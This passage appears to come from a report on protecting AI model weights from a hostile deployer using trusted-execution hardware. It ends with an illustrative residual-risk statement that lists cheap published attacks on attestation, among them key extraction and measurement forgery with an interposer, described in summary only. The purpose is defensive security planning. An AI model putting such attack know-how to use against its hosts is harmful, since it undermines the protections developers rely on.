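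Intel and AMD's exclusion of physical attacks is more defensible than critics sometimes suggest, because many customers mainly fear other tenants, remote intruders or a careless administrator. Chuang and colleagues in effect accept the exclusion when they advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider, but a developer that suspects the deployer cannot follow that advice.

Thiergart and colleagues hold that some models, though not all, need protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Their main case is a developer close to automating AI research, whose model would be worth a state's full effort. The SL5 standard "could plausibly thwart" such an operation, so some risk remains even for a developer that meets it.

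In the running example, the model is valuable and the deployer is hostile, so of the three requirements, only resistance to state attackers fits. Current accelerators do not meet it, so the developer cannot solve the problem by choosing a better certificate. It can keep its most dangerous models in-house and ship only those whose theft it could tolerate.

### A model residual-risk statement

The statement below shows how a developer might record that decision. It assumes that the deployer's servers use Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs, and that the model has no abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The attack costs come from published research, but the terms of acceptance are illustrative.

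| Item | Statement, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Asset | Secrecy of the weights. One readable copy means total loss. |
| Adversary | The deployer, or anyone who controls it. The statement does not cover theft of the chip makers' signing keys or a break-in at the developer. |
| Access | Administrator rights and unlimited physical access to 1,000 servers. |
| Safeguards that count | The developer's own key service, its list of approved processors, its reference values and its minimum firmware versions. |
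| Safeguards that do not count | The deployer's guards, cameras, logs and staff checks. |
| Cheapest known attacks | Extracting an attestation key from memory traffic, with equipment for under $1,000 and in about 15 minutes. Forging a measurement with an interposer whose parts cost $159. Both work on servers with current firmware. |
| Reach | One compromised server exposes the weights that all 1,000 share. |
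| Chance of detection | About 10 percent for each inspection of 100 randomly chosen servers, if the interposer is still in place and the inspector recognises it. Lower if the deployer has removed it. |
| What the developer can do afterwards | Refuse further keys and sue. It cannot recover the weights. |
| Confidence | High that the attacks work, because researchers have demonstrated them. Low about whether this deployer will try. |
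| Conclusion | The hardware protects the weights against outsiders without physical access and against ordinary administrators. It does not reliably protect them against the deployer. |
| Acceptance | The developer's board accepts the possible commercial loss for this model only. |
| Conditions | A model with more dangerous abilities stays on the developer's premises. The deployer admits the developer's inspectors without notice. |
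| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if researchers publish a relevant attack, the deployer changes owner or the developer updates the model. |
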